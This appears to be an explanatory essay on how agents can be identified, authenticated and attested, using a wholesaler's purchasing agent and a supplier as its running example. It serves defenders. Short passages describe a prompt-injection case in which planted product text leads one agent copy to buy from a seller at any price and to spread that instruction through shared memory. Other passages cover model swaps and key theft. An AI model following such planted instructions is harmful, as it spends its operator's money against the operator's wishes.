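# Technical identity for AI agents: identification, authentication and attestation

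## Three questions about an agent, and the tools for answering them

An AI agent is software in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out through tools, such as a product search or a payment service. Agents now deal with systems that belong to others, such as a shop, a bank or a company with its own agent. Whoever runs such a system is a relying party, which must decide whether to deal with the agent based only on what it can find out remotely. Technical identity is the set of methods for finding this out. Most of them come from ordinary computer security and are older than language models.

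The methods are used to answer three questions. The first is which agent this is. Answering it is called identification and relies on an identifier, a string that refers to one agent and that the relying party can use to look up facts about it. The second is whether the agent controls the credential it presents, which is the key or token that belongs to that identifier. Proving control is called authentication. The third is what the agent is running, since its operator, the person or organisation that configures and runs it, may have promised a certain program, model and set of rules. Attestation is evidence of what software and configuration a machine is running, for a party that cannot see the machine.

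A sound answer to one of these questions does not necessarily answer the others. For example, a certificate can be valid while the software behind it is wrong. Sharif (2026), in *Agent Identity Framework*, rightly complains that discussions of agent security often conflate concerns that should be kept separate.

### What an agent consists of

A wholesaler might use a purchasing agent to order stock from outside suppliers, with a spending limit of €5,000 per order. If the agent sends an order to a supplier that has never dealt with it, the supplier must decide whether to fill the order. In this example, the wholesaler is the operator and the supplier is the relying party.

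*AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent as a workload (a running process, container or service) that loops between a language model and a set of tools. The workload gathers context, which can include the user's request, standing instructions, tool descriptions and the results of earlier steps, and sends it to the model. It then calls the tool specified in the model's output, adds the result to the context and repeats the loop until the task is finished. When packing tape runs low, for example, the purchasing agent might go through the loop once to search the catalogue, again to compare two offers and a third time to pay.

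These are its parts:

- Runtime code, the program that runs the loop. The wholesaler ships it as a container image, an archive that holds a program together with everything it needs to run.
- Model weights, the numbers that training produced and that determine the model's outputs. The wholesaler uses an open-weight model, one that anybody can download and run.
- A system prompt, the standing instructions that go to the model with every task. Here they cover which goods to buy and how to choose between offers.
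- A policy, meaning rules that the runtime enforces whatever the model puts out. The spending policy is a small file with the €5,000 limit in it, and the runtime checks every order against that file before it calls the payment tool.
- Tool definitions, which describe the catalogue tool and the payment tool to the model and give the runtime the address of each.
- Memory, whatever the agent carries over from one step or task to the next, such as past orders and notes on suppliers.
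- Credentials, a private key and a certificate.

Memory and credentials change while the agent runs. The other five parts stay the same between releases, so the wholesaler can record in advance exactly what they should be. This gives a distant party some hope of checking them. The memory grows with every order, so nobody can record its contents in advance.

The model and the credentials also sit in different places. Kasselman and colleagues draw the model as a separate box outside the workload, and it may well run in another company's data centre. In their July 2026 revision, they go further and forbid the model any access to the agent's credentials. They do this because of prompt injection, in which an attacker plants text in the material an agent reads and the model processes it as an instruction. A model with no access to a key cannot leak it. This is good practice, but it also means that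 the runtime signs an order in the same way whichever model chose it.

### Hashes, keys, signatures and certificates

A cryptographic hash function takes data of any length and returns a short string of fixed length. SHA-256, a widely used one, returns 256 bits, which people usually write as 64 hexadecimal characters. If someone changes the limit in the spending policy from 5,000 to 50,000, the new hash looks nothing like the old one. There are more possible files than hashes, so some different files must share a hash. But finding such a pair by brute force would take around 2^128 attempts, so in practice two files with the same hash are the same file.

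Anyone who holds the file can recompute its hash, so, as Sharif observes, it does not matter who computed it first. A hash doesn't show who wrote the file, whether the file is any good, or which machine it is on. A supplier that receives the correct hash of the spending policy can't tell from it which policy is on the wholesaler's machine.

Signatures need a key pair, two mathematically linked numbers. The owner keeps the private key secret and hands out the public key freely. Two operations go with them:

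signature = Sign(private key, message)

Verify(public key, message, signature) = accept or reject

Verification succeeds only if the signature came from the matching private key and nobody has altered the message since. For agents, Sharif recommends the ECDSA algorithm on the standard P-256 curve, which produces 64-byte signatures. A valid signature shows that someone with the private key signed exactly this message, but not who that was, because a thief with a copy of the key can produce equally valid signatures.

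The supplier then has a public key but doesn't know whose it is. A certificate is a statement, signed by an issuer, that the public key belongs to a particular identifier for a certain period. To rely on it, the supplier must already have the issuer's public key and some reason to trust the issuer. Sharif's version is a signed document called an "agent passport", and the worked example is for a "procurement-bot". It contains the bot's public key, the issuer's name, the person the bot acts for, a list of capabilities and a validity period of three months, all under the issuer's signature. It also has a version field, set to 1.0.0. The supplier can verify the signature over that field, but the field only records what the issuer wrote on the day of issue. The wholesaler could install version 2 an hour later without changing the passport. An agent can also sign its own passport, but then no third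 party vouches for it, and Sharif gives such passports the lowest trust level.

Another tool is the nonce, a random number used only once. Without it, an eavesdropper could record a signed message and resend it later, and the signature would still verify. The supplier sends the agent a new nonce, the agent signs it, and the supplier verifies the signature with the public key from the certificate. The signature must be new because the nonce was only just generated. This exchange is called proof of possession because it shows that the agent holds the matching private key. A nonce can also show that attestation evidence is recent.

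Authentication also differs from authorisation. Authentication establishes whether the agent controls its credential, while authorisation determines what it may do. If the purchasing agent signs a fresh nonce correctly and then places an order for €7,000, it has authenticated itself but has no authority for the order. Web standards make a similar distinction. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) describes OAuth as a standard for authorisation and OpenID Connect as an authentication protocol on top of it. A service that follows Sharif's recommended procedure verifies the passport first, and only then considers policy and circumstances such as a spending limit. Authorisation needs the answers to the three questions as inputs and cannot supply them.

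### Where the three answers come apart

Four situations that the supplier might face, without knowing which one it is in:

| Situation | Which agent does the identifier name? | Does the sender control the key? | Does the software match what the wholesaler approved? |
|---|---|---|---|
| An impostor has copied the identifier and nothing else | The wholesaler's agent | No | Unknown |
| A thief has copied the private key | The wholesaler's agent | Yes | No, the thief runs other software |
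| Someone has swapped the agent's model | The wholesaler's agent | Yes | No, the weights differ |
| An unknown firm runs an exact copy under its own key | An agent the supplier has no record of | Yes | Yes |

The impostor is the easy case because asking it to sign a nonce is enough to expose it, but someone has to ask. In April 2026, Sharif surveyed more than 1,900 servers for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools, and found that 99.4 percent had no cryptographic identity verification, no message signing and no replay protection. The count is Sharif's own and covers the tools' side of the connection, not the agents'. Still, it means that the purchasing agent might send its queries to a false catalogue and have no way to notice.

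The stolen key is a harder case because the thief passes the authentication check. The check works correctly, since it tests control of the key and the thief has control. But concluding that whoever controls the key is the wholesaler's agent requires assuming that the key has never leaked, which a signature cannot show.

Hardware such as a YubiKey, a small security token, can help here by generating a private key internally and issuing a certificate showing that the key originated there. The Unmitigated Risk blog essay *Attestation, What It Really Proves and Why Everyone Is About to Care* separates this kind of evidence from evidence about running code, and insists that neither can substitute for the other. In the swapped-model example, suppose the wholesaler's key sits in hardware and has never leaked. The company hosting the model replaces it with a smaller one to save money, the new model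 confuses a price per box with a price per pallet, and the runtime still signs the resulting order with the properly protected key. Sharif makes a related point about OAuth, which "authenticates the container" but not the thing inside that makes the decisions.

Anyone can download an open-weight model, and if the container image, prompt and policy also leak, a stranger can assemble an exact copy of the agent. Every hash will match, because identical files have identical hashes. The supplier would know exactly what software it was dealing with, but not whom to invoice.

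### Three uses of the word "attestation"

Suppose the wholesaler assures the supplier that its agent "has a valid attestation". The supplier should ask what kind, because people who write about agents use the word for at least three different things.

In trusted computing, attestation is evidence that a machine provides about itself, signed with a key that the machine's owner cannot simply extract and use. Unmitigated Risk contrasts it with a bare claim that anyone can forge, such as the line of text a web browser sends to identify its device as an iPhone. The attestation is signed inside a protection boundary, such as a separate area of the processor, and the evidence is as strong as that boundary. In the terminology of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops the internet's technical standards, an attester produces the evidence, a verifier checks it, and a relying party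 decides what to do. In the example, the attester would be the server on which the purchasing agent runs. Its processor signs hashes of the software that the machine loaded, and the signed result is called a quote.

Elsewhere, an attestation is any signed statement. This usage is standard in software supply chains, where people want to know how a program was built. SLSA's *Software attestations*, part of a framework for supply-chain security, defines a software attestation as an authenticated statement about a software artifact and warns readers not to confuse it with remote attestation. Such a statement identifies its subject, usually by hash, and makes an explicit claim about it. A bare signature over a file is less clear, because it might mean "I built this" or "this is fit for use", depending on what the signer and verifier have agreed. The wholesaler's build system could sign a statement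 that the container image with a certain hash was built from a certain version of the source code. That would be useful, but it would not show whether that image is the one now running.

Sharif also uses the word in this broad sense, with "Who says so?" as the question behind it. The draft's four categories are statements about an agent's identity, code, actions and trustworthiness. A statement about code can come from a remote attestation service or from the operator, and the difference matters greatly to the supplier because the operator is the party it is trying to check. Sharif warns that a malicious operator can sign statements that are cryptographically valid but false, and proposes a separate layer of "evidence", artifacts that anyone can check without trusting their producer, chiefly hashes and chained logs. This works well for detecting later changes to a record. It works less well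 against an operator who lies from the start, because a log that begins with a false entry can still have a valid chain, and Sharif concedes that a chain alone cannot show that early records are genuine. A quote doesn't fit the scheme neatly either, because it comes from a machine rather than from the operator but is worth nothing to someone who distrusts the chip's maker.

Attestation can also mean the check that an issuer makes before it gives a workload a credential. In their March 2026 draft, Kasselman and colleagues compare this to the identity check a person goes through when opening an account. A component on the platform collects facts about the workload, such as where it is running, and passes them to an issuer. If the facts satisfy the issuer, the workload gets an identifier and a credential. SPIFFE, a widely deployed framework for workload identity, works like this. The facts may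 include a hardware quote, but they may also be only the operator's assertion. The supplier normally sees only the credential, and has to trust that the issuer's standards are adequate and that the agent hasn't changed since the check. Kasselman and colleagues recommend short-lived credentials with regular renewal, which reduces the risk that the agent has changed but doesn't remove it.

Specialists are still changing this vocabulary. The March draft lists agent attestation as a separate component. By July, Kasselman and colleagues had deleted that component, made the check part of issuing credentials and renamed it "posture assessment", though the list of acceptable facts stayed much the same. From here on, "attestation" by itself means hardware-backed evidence of what a machine is running. The clearer terms "signed statement" and "check before issue" cover the other two uses.

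### How published frameworks divide the field

The unsettled vocabulary is one reason why published frameworks are hard to line up. The paper by Booth and colleagues comes from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and is a request for comment on a planned demonstration project. Sharif's is an individual Internet-Draft, a working document without standing as a standard. The draft by Kasselman and colleagues began in the same way, but an IETF working group on workload identity has since adopted it. Set against the three questions, with two neighbouring ones added, they look like this:

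| Question | Booth and colleagues, February 2026 | Sharif, August 2026 | Kasselman and colleagues, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which agent is this? | Identification | Identity | Identifier |
| Does it control the credential? | Authentication | Identity | Credentials; authentication |
| What is it running? | No heading of its own | Partly identity, partly attestation | Attestation, before a credential is issued |
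| What may it do? | Authorization | Authorization | Authorization |
| What has it done? | Auditing and non-repudiation | Evidence | Monitoring and observability |

Booth and colleagues clearly separate identification from authentication. Under identification, they ask what metadata an agent's identity needs and whether it should be fixed or last only for a task. Under authentication, they ask what counts as strong authentication and how to issue, update and revoke keys. They have no separate heading for what the agent runs. The closest they come is asking whether organisations should tie an agent's identity to specific hardware or software, and how to enforce that. They use the word "attestation" only when describing SPIRE, the software that implements SPIFFE, where it means the check SPIRE makes before issuing a credential.

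The project's scope probably explains the gap. Booth and colleagues chose to start with agents inside an enterprise, where an organisation has more control over agents and the systems they use. They put off external agents from untrusted sources, the kind the supplier has to deal with. A company can inspect its own agent to find out what it is running, but the supplier can't inspect that agent.

Sharif's five layers are identity, authorisation, attestation, evidence and trust. The bottom layer, identity, covers the question "Who is acting?" It includes both the identifier and the proof of control, so it doesn't show whether a key theft breaks identification or authentication. It also includes the question of which code and model an instance (one running copy of an agent) is running, although Sharif returns to code two layers up, under attestation. The order is also odd, because putting authorisation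 before attestation suggests that a service could decide what an agent may do before checking anything about its software. Sharif's procedure for incoming requests has a better order. The service checks the agent's trust level before it applies policy, and trust depends partly on whether the agent runs a known version of its code.

Of the three, Kasselman and colleagues come closest to separating the questions. They state that an identifier is insufficient unless the relying party can verify that the agent controls it. In their scheme, however, attestation serves the issuer of the credential. A supplier who wanted to see the evidence directly would need something more, though a credential can optionally include that evidence.

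NIST's February concept paper drew more than 600 responses, and the project now covers consumer as well as enterprise uses, according to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* (2026). In a later post, NIST argued that agents need their own identifiers and credentials, bound to the identity of the user or system that operates them. Respondents disagreed over whether this requires new standards or adapting existing ones, and more of them favoured adapting, as NIST's Ryan Galluzzo reported in Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents* (2026). *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth et al., 2026), published on 27 October, sets out ten design principles. They treat each agent as an accountable identity, distinct from the people it works for and traceable to whoever launched it. According to Biometric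 Update, NIST acknowledges that existing standards and technology do not yet fully meet all ten.

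## Choosing what the identifier names, and keeping it stable

An identifier refers to one agent, so whoever issues it has to decide what counts as one agent. This is hard because software is easy to copy and operators keep changing it. For example, a wholesaler might replace its purchasing agent's model in March, run three copies during a busy April and merge their notes on suppliers in May. Whether a supplier is still dealing with the same agent in June depends on what the wholesaler chose the identifier to name.

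### Model, configured agent, instance or workload

The broadest thing an identifier can name is the model. An identifier for an open-weight model gives the supplier a rough idea of what the agent can do, but thousands of firms may run the same weights, so the supplier can't tell from it which firm to invoice. A narrower choice is the configured agent, which is the model plus the runtime code, prompt, policy and tools that one operator has assembled for one job. The purchasing agent is a configured agent.

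An instance is narrower still. Suppose the wholesaler runs three copies of the agent, one each to order packaging, stationery and cleaning products. The copies start from identical files but read different things during the day. If a dishonest seller hides instructions in a product description, the stationery copy may start buying from that seller at any price while the other two carry on normally. A supplier that knows only the configured agent's identifier can't block the hijacked copy without blocking all three.

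A workload doesn't always correspond to a single instance. One server process can handle many conversations, and an instance can outlive its workload, for example if a container crashes and the wholesaler reloads the saved context into a new one. Kasselman and colleagues treat the agent as a workload and require it to have exactly one identifier, which stays the same for the lifetime of the workload's identity. This works well for access control inside a company, where all the copies of a service usually have the same permissions and often share an identifier. It is less helpful to a supplier trying to identify which of three copies placed a strange order.

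*What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* (Flanagan, 2026) reports that the IETF's groups for OAuth and workload identity discussed this gap at a meeting in San Francisco. Flanagan thinks the field has often been imprecise about whether an OAuth client identifier names a piece of software or one instance of it, and argues that the right level of identification depends on why a service wants to know. Working out who is liable for a bad purchase requires knowing which entities were involved and what authority they had. A shop that only wants to offer agents a more efficient interface may not need to identify the agent at all.

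### An identifier and its attributes

In *IDs for AI Systems*, Chan, Kolt and colleagues (2024) argue for naming instances. They define an ID as containing an identifier, a unique string that refers to an instance, and attributes, any information that might matter to someone dealing with that instance. Attributes might include a system card (the developer's published description of a system), a record of past incidents, or the IDs of the instances that created this one. They compare an ID to an aircraft's tail number, which names one plane and lets an inspector look up its maintenance history. An ID can also carry information about the whole type, since instances of the same type may share a fault, as Boeing 747s may.

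In their basic definition, an instance corresponds to a context window (the text that the model can take into account) and an initial user. A continuous chat session is one instance. Regenerating a response creates another, because the two histories can then develop separately. Their more general definition replaces the context window with a history of interaction.

The line belongs here because an instance's history can affect what it does next, while events in another instance cannot, unless the two interact or change something they share, such as a bank account. So an incident involving the stationery copy is a reason to be careful with that copy but, by default, not with the others.

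Shared memory weakens this argument. If the hijacked copy writes "always prefer this seller" into notes that all three copies use, the other two may later follow that instruction. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that their basic definition omits memory, and they allow for effects through shared state. But such effects are routine among agents that share notes, so a supplier that blocks a single instance may not have contained the problem.

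An ID also has to reach the supplier intact and belong to the agent that presents it. Chan and colleagues list three threats:

- Tampering, where an attacker changes the ID in transit, for example by deleting an incident. An encrypted connection that detects alterations protects against this.
- ID spoofing, where an attacker makes up an ID and claims that the wholesaler issued it. The supplier can detect this if the wholesaler signs its IDs.
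- Instance spoofing, where an attacker copies one of the wholesaler's genuine IDs and presents it for a different agent. The signature is no help here, because the ID really did come from the wholesaler.

One proposed defense against instance spoofing is to borrow from C2PA, a standard for recording where digital content came from, which can bind an ID to particular outputs. When two systems are connected directly, the ID can instead include a public key, and the agent can prove that it controls the matching private key.

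Even then, the supplier must trust the ID's author, and the attributes may be wrong. Chan and colleagues note that, as of April 2024, OpenAI had released new versions of GPT-4 without updating its system card. An ID could therefore have contained a verifiable link to a description of an older version.

### Three ways to form an identifier

The simplest method is for an operator or registry to assign a name and record what it refers to. The IETF's WIMSE identifiers for workloads work this way. SPIFFE identifiers are one kind, and each consists of a trust domain, which covers the systems under one issuing authority, and a path within that domain. Agent cards, part of the Agent2Agent protocol for communication between agents, also rely on assigned names. An agent card is a file listing the agent's name, address and skills, which the operator publishes, typically under its own web domain.

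Another method is to generate a key pair and use a hash of the public key as the identifier. Nobody has to approve the identifier, and anyone who receives the public key can recompute the hash. The Agent Trust Infrastructure design derives its identifiers from keys. Some decentralised identifiers (DIDs), a format standardised by the World Wide Web Consortium, are also derived from keys. A DID leads to a document that contains public keys and addresses for reaching whatever the DID names. One common kind of DID, did:web, is built from a domain name, so *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues, 2026) is too broad when it describes DIDs in general as created from a public key.

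Ramil and colleagues argue that central registration suits agents badly. It depends on a registrar that everyone trusts and a single, lasting endpoint, but operators can fork, clone and retire agents at machine speed on platforms that don't trust one another. This is a good argument against registering every new agent with one global office, but a weaker one against assigned names in general. The wholesaler already controls a domain, and its software can assign a thousand names under it in a second without anyone else's approval.

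The last method is to hash the configuration. The operator makes a manifest, a list of the agent's components with the hash of each, and uses the hash of the manifest as the identifier. The table compares the three methods, assuming the manifest covers the five parts that stay the same between releases and leaves out memory and credentials. A copy here is a new instance started from the same files, while a fork splits a running agent into two that share a history up to that point.

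| Event | Assigned name | Hash of public key | Hash of configuration |
|---|---|---|---|
| The operator replaces the key | Same; the issuer certifies the new key | Changes | Same |
| The operator updates the model | Same | Same | Changes |
| Someone copies the agent | The issuer decides | Changes if the copy has its own key | Same |
| The agent forks | The issuer decides which branch keeps the name | Same for any branch that keeps the key | Same for both branches |
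| The operator moves the memory to another agent | Stays with the old agent | Stays with the old key | Same for both agents |
| The agent creates a sub-agent | The issuer can assign a related name | New, if the sub-agent has its own key | New, unless the configuration is identical |

The first two rows show the main dilemma. An assigned name can survive every update, so the supplier can attach years of paid invoices to it, but for the same reason the supplier can't tell from the name which model is running today. Ramil and colleagues describe how an attacker could exploit this by registering a valid DID, building up a good reputation and then secretly swapping in a malicious model while the DID stays valid.

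A configuration hash would reveal the swap if the supplier had a trustworthy way to learn the new hash. But it also changes when someone corrects a comma in the system prompt, and then the supplier's payment records list an identifier the agent no longer has. A hash of a public key contains no information about the software, so it would not reveal the swap, and it changes when the operator replaces the key. The operator could use the old key to sign a message naming the new one, but if the operator is replacing the key because someone stole it, the thief can sign such a message too.

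No single string can both stay the same through updates and change with the content. The practical solution is to keep a stable name and record the configuration hash beside it as an attribute, replacing the hash with each release. Chan and colleagues propose a slightly different scheme for companies that run AI systems for users, in which the identifier has one part for the system and another for the instance. The system part changes if the underlying model changes, and a fine-tuned version gets a new system identifier that links back to the original. A relying party can then recover the history by following the links.

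They also advise on copies and forks. A saved session should keep its ID when a user reloads it, because its earlier incidents and context still matter. If a session splits into two branches, each should have its own ID and a link to their common ancestor. If several instances combine to form a new one, the new instance should get its own ID with links to each of the originals, because they may keep running.

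A user can easily avoid these links by pasting an old conversation into a new session, and the company running the system will see no connection between the two. The company could look for similarities between a user's sessions, but Chan and colleagues regard this as invasive and possibly appropriate only where the stakes are high.

Moving or erasing an agent's memory causes the same trouble. The wholesaler could load the purchasing agent's notes into a new agent with a new name, which would then have the old agent's experience without its record of complaints. It could also keep the name and wipe the memory, so that the agent the supplier trusts no longer remembers any agreement it made. None of the three kinds of identifier would reveal either change, so the supplier would have to rely on the wholesaler to report it.

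### How long the identifier must be

An identifier made from a hash must also be long enough that two agents don't end up with the same one. Developers sometimes cut the 256 bits of a SHA-256 hash to fewer, which makes it easier to display or store. Let n be the number of agents and N the number of possible identifiers. There are about n²/2 pairs of agents, and each pair matches with probability 1/N, so the chance of at least one collision is approximately

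P ≈ 1 − e^(−n²/2N)

With 2^32 agents (about 4.3 billion) and identifiers cut to 64 bits, n² and N both equal 2^64, so the exponent is −1/2 and the collision probability P is about 39 percent. That is far too high for a system that needs every identifier to be unique. With all 256 bits, the expected number of collisions is 2^63/2^256 = 2^−193, or about 8 × 10^−59, which is negligible.

Deliberate collisions are a greater danger. With 2^32 agents and 64-bit identifiers, each new key an attacker generates has a 1 in 2^32 chance of matching the identifier of some existing agent. After around four billion attempts, which a desktop computer can manage, the attacker can expect to hold a working key for somebody else's identifier. Matching the wholesaler's agent specifically would take around 2^64 attempts, which is much harder but still not hard enough to rely on.

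A registry can use shorter identifiers because it can check each new one against its list and draw again if that one is taken. *Agent Identity Registry System* (Drake, 2026) proposes random decimal numbers, which have ten digits in its examples. Without the check, there would be an even chance of a collision among ten-digit numbers after about 118,000 agents.

### The purchasing agent's identifier

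The supplier mainly wants to know whose agent it is dealing with and whether earlier orders went well. So the wholesaler names the configured agent, as a continuing service that it is responsible for, and assigns this SPIFFE identifier:

`spiffe://wholesaler.example/agents/purchasing`

The trust domain is `wholesaler.example`, and the rest is the path. The wholesaler keeps a record under this name with its company registration number, the agent's current public key, and the current release's date and configuration hash. Each running copy also gets an instance number, which it includes with its orders. If copy 2 starts behaving strangely, the supplier can report it without closing the wholesaler's account.

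The agent keeps its name when the wholesaler updates its model or replaces its key. A model update changes the configuration hash, and the issuer certifies any new key. If the wholesaler builds a different agent to sell surplus stock, that agent gets a new name, even if it uses the same model and most of the same code. A sub-agent that arranges freight could be named `agents/purchasing/freight`. The path only reflects how the wholesaler organises names, so the supplier shouldn't infer from the apparent relationship that the sub-agent may spend money.

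The SPIFFE format alone doesn't stop an impostor from setting up a trust domain also called `wholesaler.example`. The supplier must therefore get the issuer's public key through a channel it already trusts, such as the wholesaler's website or an existing contract. Drake's registry proposal similarly lets an organisation issue identifiers under its own domain only if it publishes a certain file there, and relying parties must reject its tokens if they can't confirm that it controls the domain.

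### Registration, retirement and counting

Registration creates the record that connects an identifier to facts about the agent. Operators are more likely to make mistakes at retirement. If the wholesaler retires the purchasing agent and later gives its name to a new one, the supplier's logs will appear to show that the new agent placed the old orders. The new agent may also receive permissions that somebody forgot to cancel.

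Drake deals with this by giving each agent two names. The canonical identifier is a permanent number that the registry never retires, transfers or reassigns. The handle is an optional, readable alias, which can lapse without renewal or be retired after a dispute. Relying parties must use the canonical identifier in long-term records. Nobody can revoke the identity itself, although the registry can disable a handle or a link to a device. In Drake's words, the registry is "a birth certificate office, not a police department". The comparison makes sense if a retired agent can no longer act but the record of what it did remains.

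But even if an agent's record is permanent, its operator can escape a bad reputation by registering a new agent. An operator can also register many agents at once, which is known as a Sybil attack. If 500 agents leave good reviews for a seller, the supplier can't tell from their valid identifiers whether they represent 500 satisfied customers or one person with a script. No two agents share an identifier, but one operator can have many agents, so there may be far fewer customers than identifiers.

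Drake proposes linking identities to hardware. Each identity in the two highest tiers needs a separate device containing a key that the manufacturer has certified. For the highest tier the device is a security chip in a computer, and for the second it can be a YubiKey. The registry keeps an index of devices and accepts each one for only one identity, so 500 identities need 500 devices. Drake argues that this makes large-scale identity fraud "economically infeasible".

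That depends on what each identity is worth. A €30 device could seriously deter a spammer, who earns almost nothing from each account, but it is a small expense for a fraudster who hopes to receive €5,000 of goods without paying. The scheme also suits data centres poorly, because one server with one security chip may run fifty agents. Virtual chips get around this, but Drake acknowledges in a table of trust tiers that they don't limit whoever controls the virtual machines. Agents with only a software key can join at the lowest tier and build a reputation over time.

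Drake's proposal is an individual Internet-Draft from 1id.com, a company that the draft names as an issuer of identities. The proposal's shared global namespace can't open until somebody sets up an authority to govern it. By version 05, in October 2026, the title had changed from "Hardware-Anchored Identity" to "Durable Identity". A simpler way to count customers is to link each agent to a legal entity and count the entities. People can register many companies too, but that takes more effort than generating keys.

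### National schemes in Estonia and China

Governments already register people and companies, so they could provide that link. In June 2026, an advisory board set up by Estonia's prime minister agreed to go ahead with "AI ID codes", according to the Estonian government's *Estonia to become first country to create digital identities for AI agents* (2026). The codes are meant to let an agent act for a person or company with limited powers that others can check. A user could allow an agent to view data but not change it, or to act only within a financial limit. The government wants to avoid giving an AI assistant access to all of its user's rights, services and data.

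The announcement contains no technical design, so it is unclear whether a code would name a configured agent or an instance. A related project, the Estonian Information System Authority's *Reason Reserve / Aruait*, deals with the services that receive requests from agents. It has a budget of €1 million and runs from May 2026 to April 2028. Its tasks include working out how a public service can establish whom an agent represents and what the agent may do, and testing this on one complete service process. The authority will choose the detailed architecture after analysis and testing.

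China has gone further in specifying how identifiers are issued. On 26 June 2026, its standards administration announced GB/Z 185-2026, a seven-part series on connecting agents. The series is technical guidance, according to SESEC's *China will Accelerate Agentic AI Standardization*, and its aims include better traceability and identity management.

The second part covers identity codes, and the third covers registration, accounts, credentials and authentication. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology's *AI Enters the "Era of Collaboration"!* (2026) explains that a registration provider verifies an agent, creates an account, assigns a code from a hierarchical system and issues credentials. The provider can later update, suspend, reactivate or revoke the registration. Two agents must authenticate each other before they interact.

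Each code belongs to exactly one agent, but the ministry's explanation doesn't define when a copy counts as a separate agent. If a provider required a registration for every running copy, it would have to process one each time the wholesaler's system started another to handle a busy hour. If copies shared a code, the provider would have far less work, but the code alone wouldn't show which copy had misbehaved.

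Estonia's plan starts from the person or company that gives an agent its powers, while China's starts from the agent and its place in a registry. The supplier needs both kinds of information, because it wants to recognise the agent that placed an order and know who will pay.

### Attribution and privacy

Identifiers make it easier to find out who is responsible when something goes wrong. Chan and colleagues give the example of a user whose agent creates sub-agents at several companies to make scam phone calls. A telephone provider records each sub-agent's ID, and investigators follow the links back to the original agent and its user. Because police could also trace internet addresses, Chan and colleagues conclude that IDs might save time but not make anything new possible. They also warn against treating an ID as conclusive, because an attacker who misuses someone else's ID could get an innocent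 user accused.

The same records can expose people who have done nothing wrong. If an agent presents the same identifier everywhere, separate services can combine their records, even if the identifier is a random string. Flanagan imagines someone who asks an agent to find a cheap flight that accommodates a medical condition and gets them to a job interview without their employer finding out. No single participant needs all of that information, but a common identifier could let someone piece it together. Businesses' secrets could be exposed in the same way. If two packaging suppliers compared their logs, the current one could learn that the wholesaler was about to leave.

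One solution is to keep the link between an agent and a person or company private until there is a reason to reveal it. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) points out that linking an agent to a legal identity doesn't require publishing that identity. A trusted intermediary could hold it and release it only to authorised parties, for example for legal action. The supplier might learn only that a real company is responsible. This keeps the company's name private, but thieves and governments may want the intermediary's database.

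It also doesn't stop services from matching records by identifier. To prevent that, the agent could use a different identifier with each supplier, which is easy if identifiers come from keys. But then a supplier can't find complaints that others have made about the same agent, and an operator can use the same technique to escape a bad record. Kasselman and colleagues' rule of one identifier per agent favours traceability, which is reasonable for agents inside a company but less so for a personal assistant that deals with a clinic, an employer and a bank.

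The wholesaler could sensibly compromise by using its real name with suppliers that extend credit and a separate identifier when it is only comparing prices. A supplier risks little by answering a price query, so it has little need to know who is asking.

A more basic objection to relying on identifiers for attribution is that an agent acting outside its authority need not present one. If the hijacked stationery copy broke into another company's server, it could leave out its identifier, even if a rule required agents to identify themselves when they log in. The victim would then have to trace the attack by other means, such as internet addresses, or wait for the wholesaler to find the activity in its own logs.

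Services can still discourage anonymity. Chan and colleagues suggest that services limit the rate of requests from agents without IDs, and that banks require IDs for large transactions. They would still allow agents without IDs some access, partly because people who run their own agents might otherwise be locked out. These measures work when an agent wants something that the service can withhold. The supplier, for example, can answer a price query from anyone but refuse to ship €5,000 of packing tape to an agent that won't identify itself.

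## Proving control of a credential

The purchasing agent's identifier, `spiffe://wholesaler.example/agents/purchasing`, appears on every order, so many people besides the wholesaler will know it. Before filling an order, the supplier needs proof that the sender controls the identifier's credential. The proof takes a fraction of a second. Most of the difficulty is in deciding beforehand which program the wholesaler should give the credential to, and in replacing or canceling it later.

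### From enrolment to revocation

During enrolment, the wholesaler records in its issuing service which program may use the purchasing agent's name, and the supplier gets the issuing service's public key through a channel it already trusts. In the next step, issue, the agent's machine generates a key pair and sends the public key to the issuing service. The service checks the program and signs a certificate that links the key to the agent's identifier for a limited time, such as one hour. The private key stays on the machine.

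When the agent contacts the supplier, the supplier sends it a challenge, usually a nonce. The agent then signs fresh data:

signature = Sign(private key, nonce + supplier's name + time)

The signed message includes the supplier's name to prevent relaying. Suppose the agent also visits a dishonest seller. The seller could open its own connection to the supplier, receive a nonce and pass it to the agent as if it were the seller's own challenge. If the agent signed only the nonce, the seller could forward the signature and place orders as the wholesaler's agent. But if the agent also signs the name of the party it thinks it is dealing with, the supplier will find the seller's name in the message and reject it.

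The supplier makes four checks:

1. The issuer signed the certificate, using the key that the supplier got at enrolment.
2. The certificate hasn't expired and the wholesaler hasn't revoked it.
3. The signature verifies with the public key in the certificate.
4. The nonce is the one that the supplier just sent, and the name is the supplier's own.

If all four succeed, the supplier knows that whoever is on the other end can use the private key right now.

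Renewal repeats the issue step before the certificate expires, preferably with a new key pair, so that a leaked key can't be used after the old certificate expires. Revocation cancels a certificate early. Kasselman and colleagues treat short lifetimes as an alternative to revocation, since the issuer can just stop renewing. The wholesaler then doesn't have to distribute lists of cancelled certificates. But if the wholesaler discovers at 10:20 that a key was stolen and the certificate runs until 11:00, a supplier that checks only the dates will accept the thief's orders for another 40 minutes. For expensive orders, the wholesaler should also warn its suppliers directly. The standards that Kasselman and colleagues say agents should use include OpenID's Shared Signals Framework, which lets services notify each other of security events.

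### Bearer tokens and proof of possession

Many agents authenticate without a challenge. The service gives the agent's developer an API key, a long random string, and the agent sends it with every request. An API key is a bearer token, a credential that works for anyone who holds a copy of it. The agent has to send the key to use it, so any proxy, log or error report along the way can end up with a working copy.

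Some bearer tokens carry the issuer's signature. The signature shows that the issuer wrote the token and that nobody has altered it, but not that the sender is the party the issuer gave it to. SPIFFE includes a signed bearer token, the JWT-SVID, alongside formats that are tied to a key.

With proof of possession, the agent sends only signatures over the network, so someone who reads the supplier's logs finds a signature over an old nonce, which is useless for a new order. This doesn't stop an intruder on the agent's own machine, who may be able to copy the private key. Kasselman and colleagues suggest, but don't require, keeping keys in security hardware where it is available. An intruder then can't copy the key but may still be able to make the hardware sign things while the break-in lasts.

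### Proving control over a connection or a message

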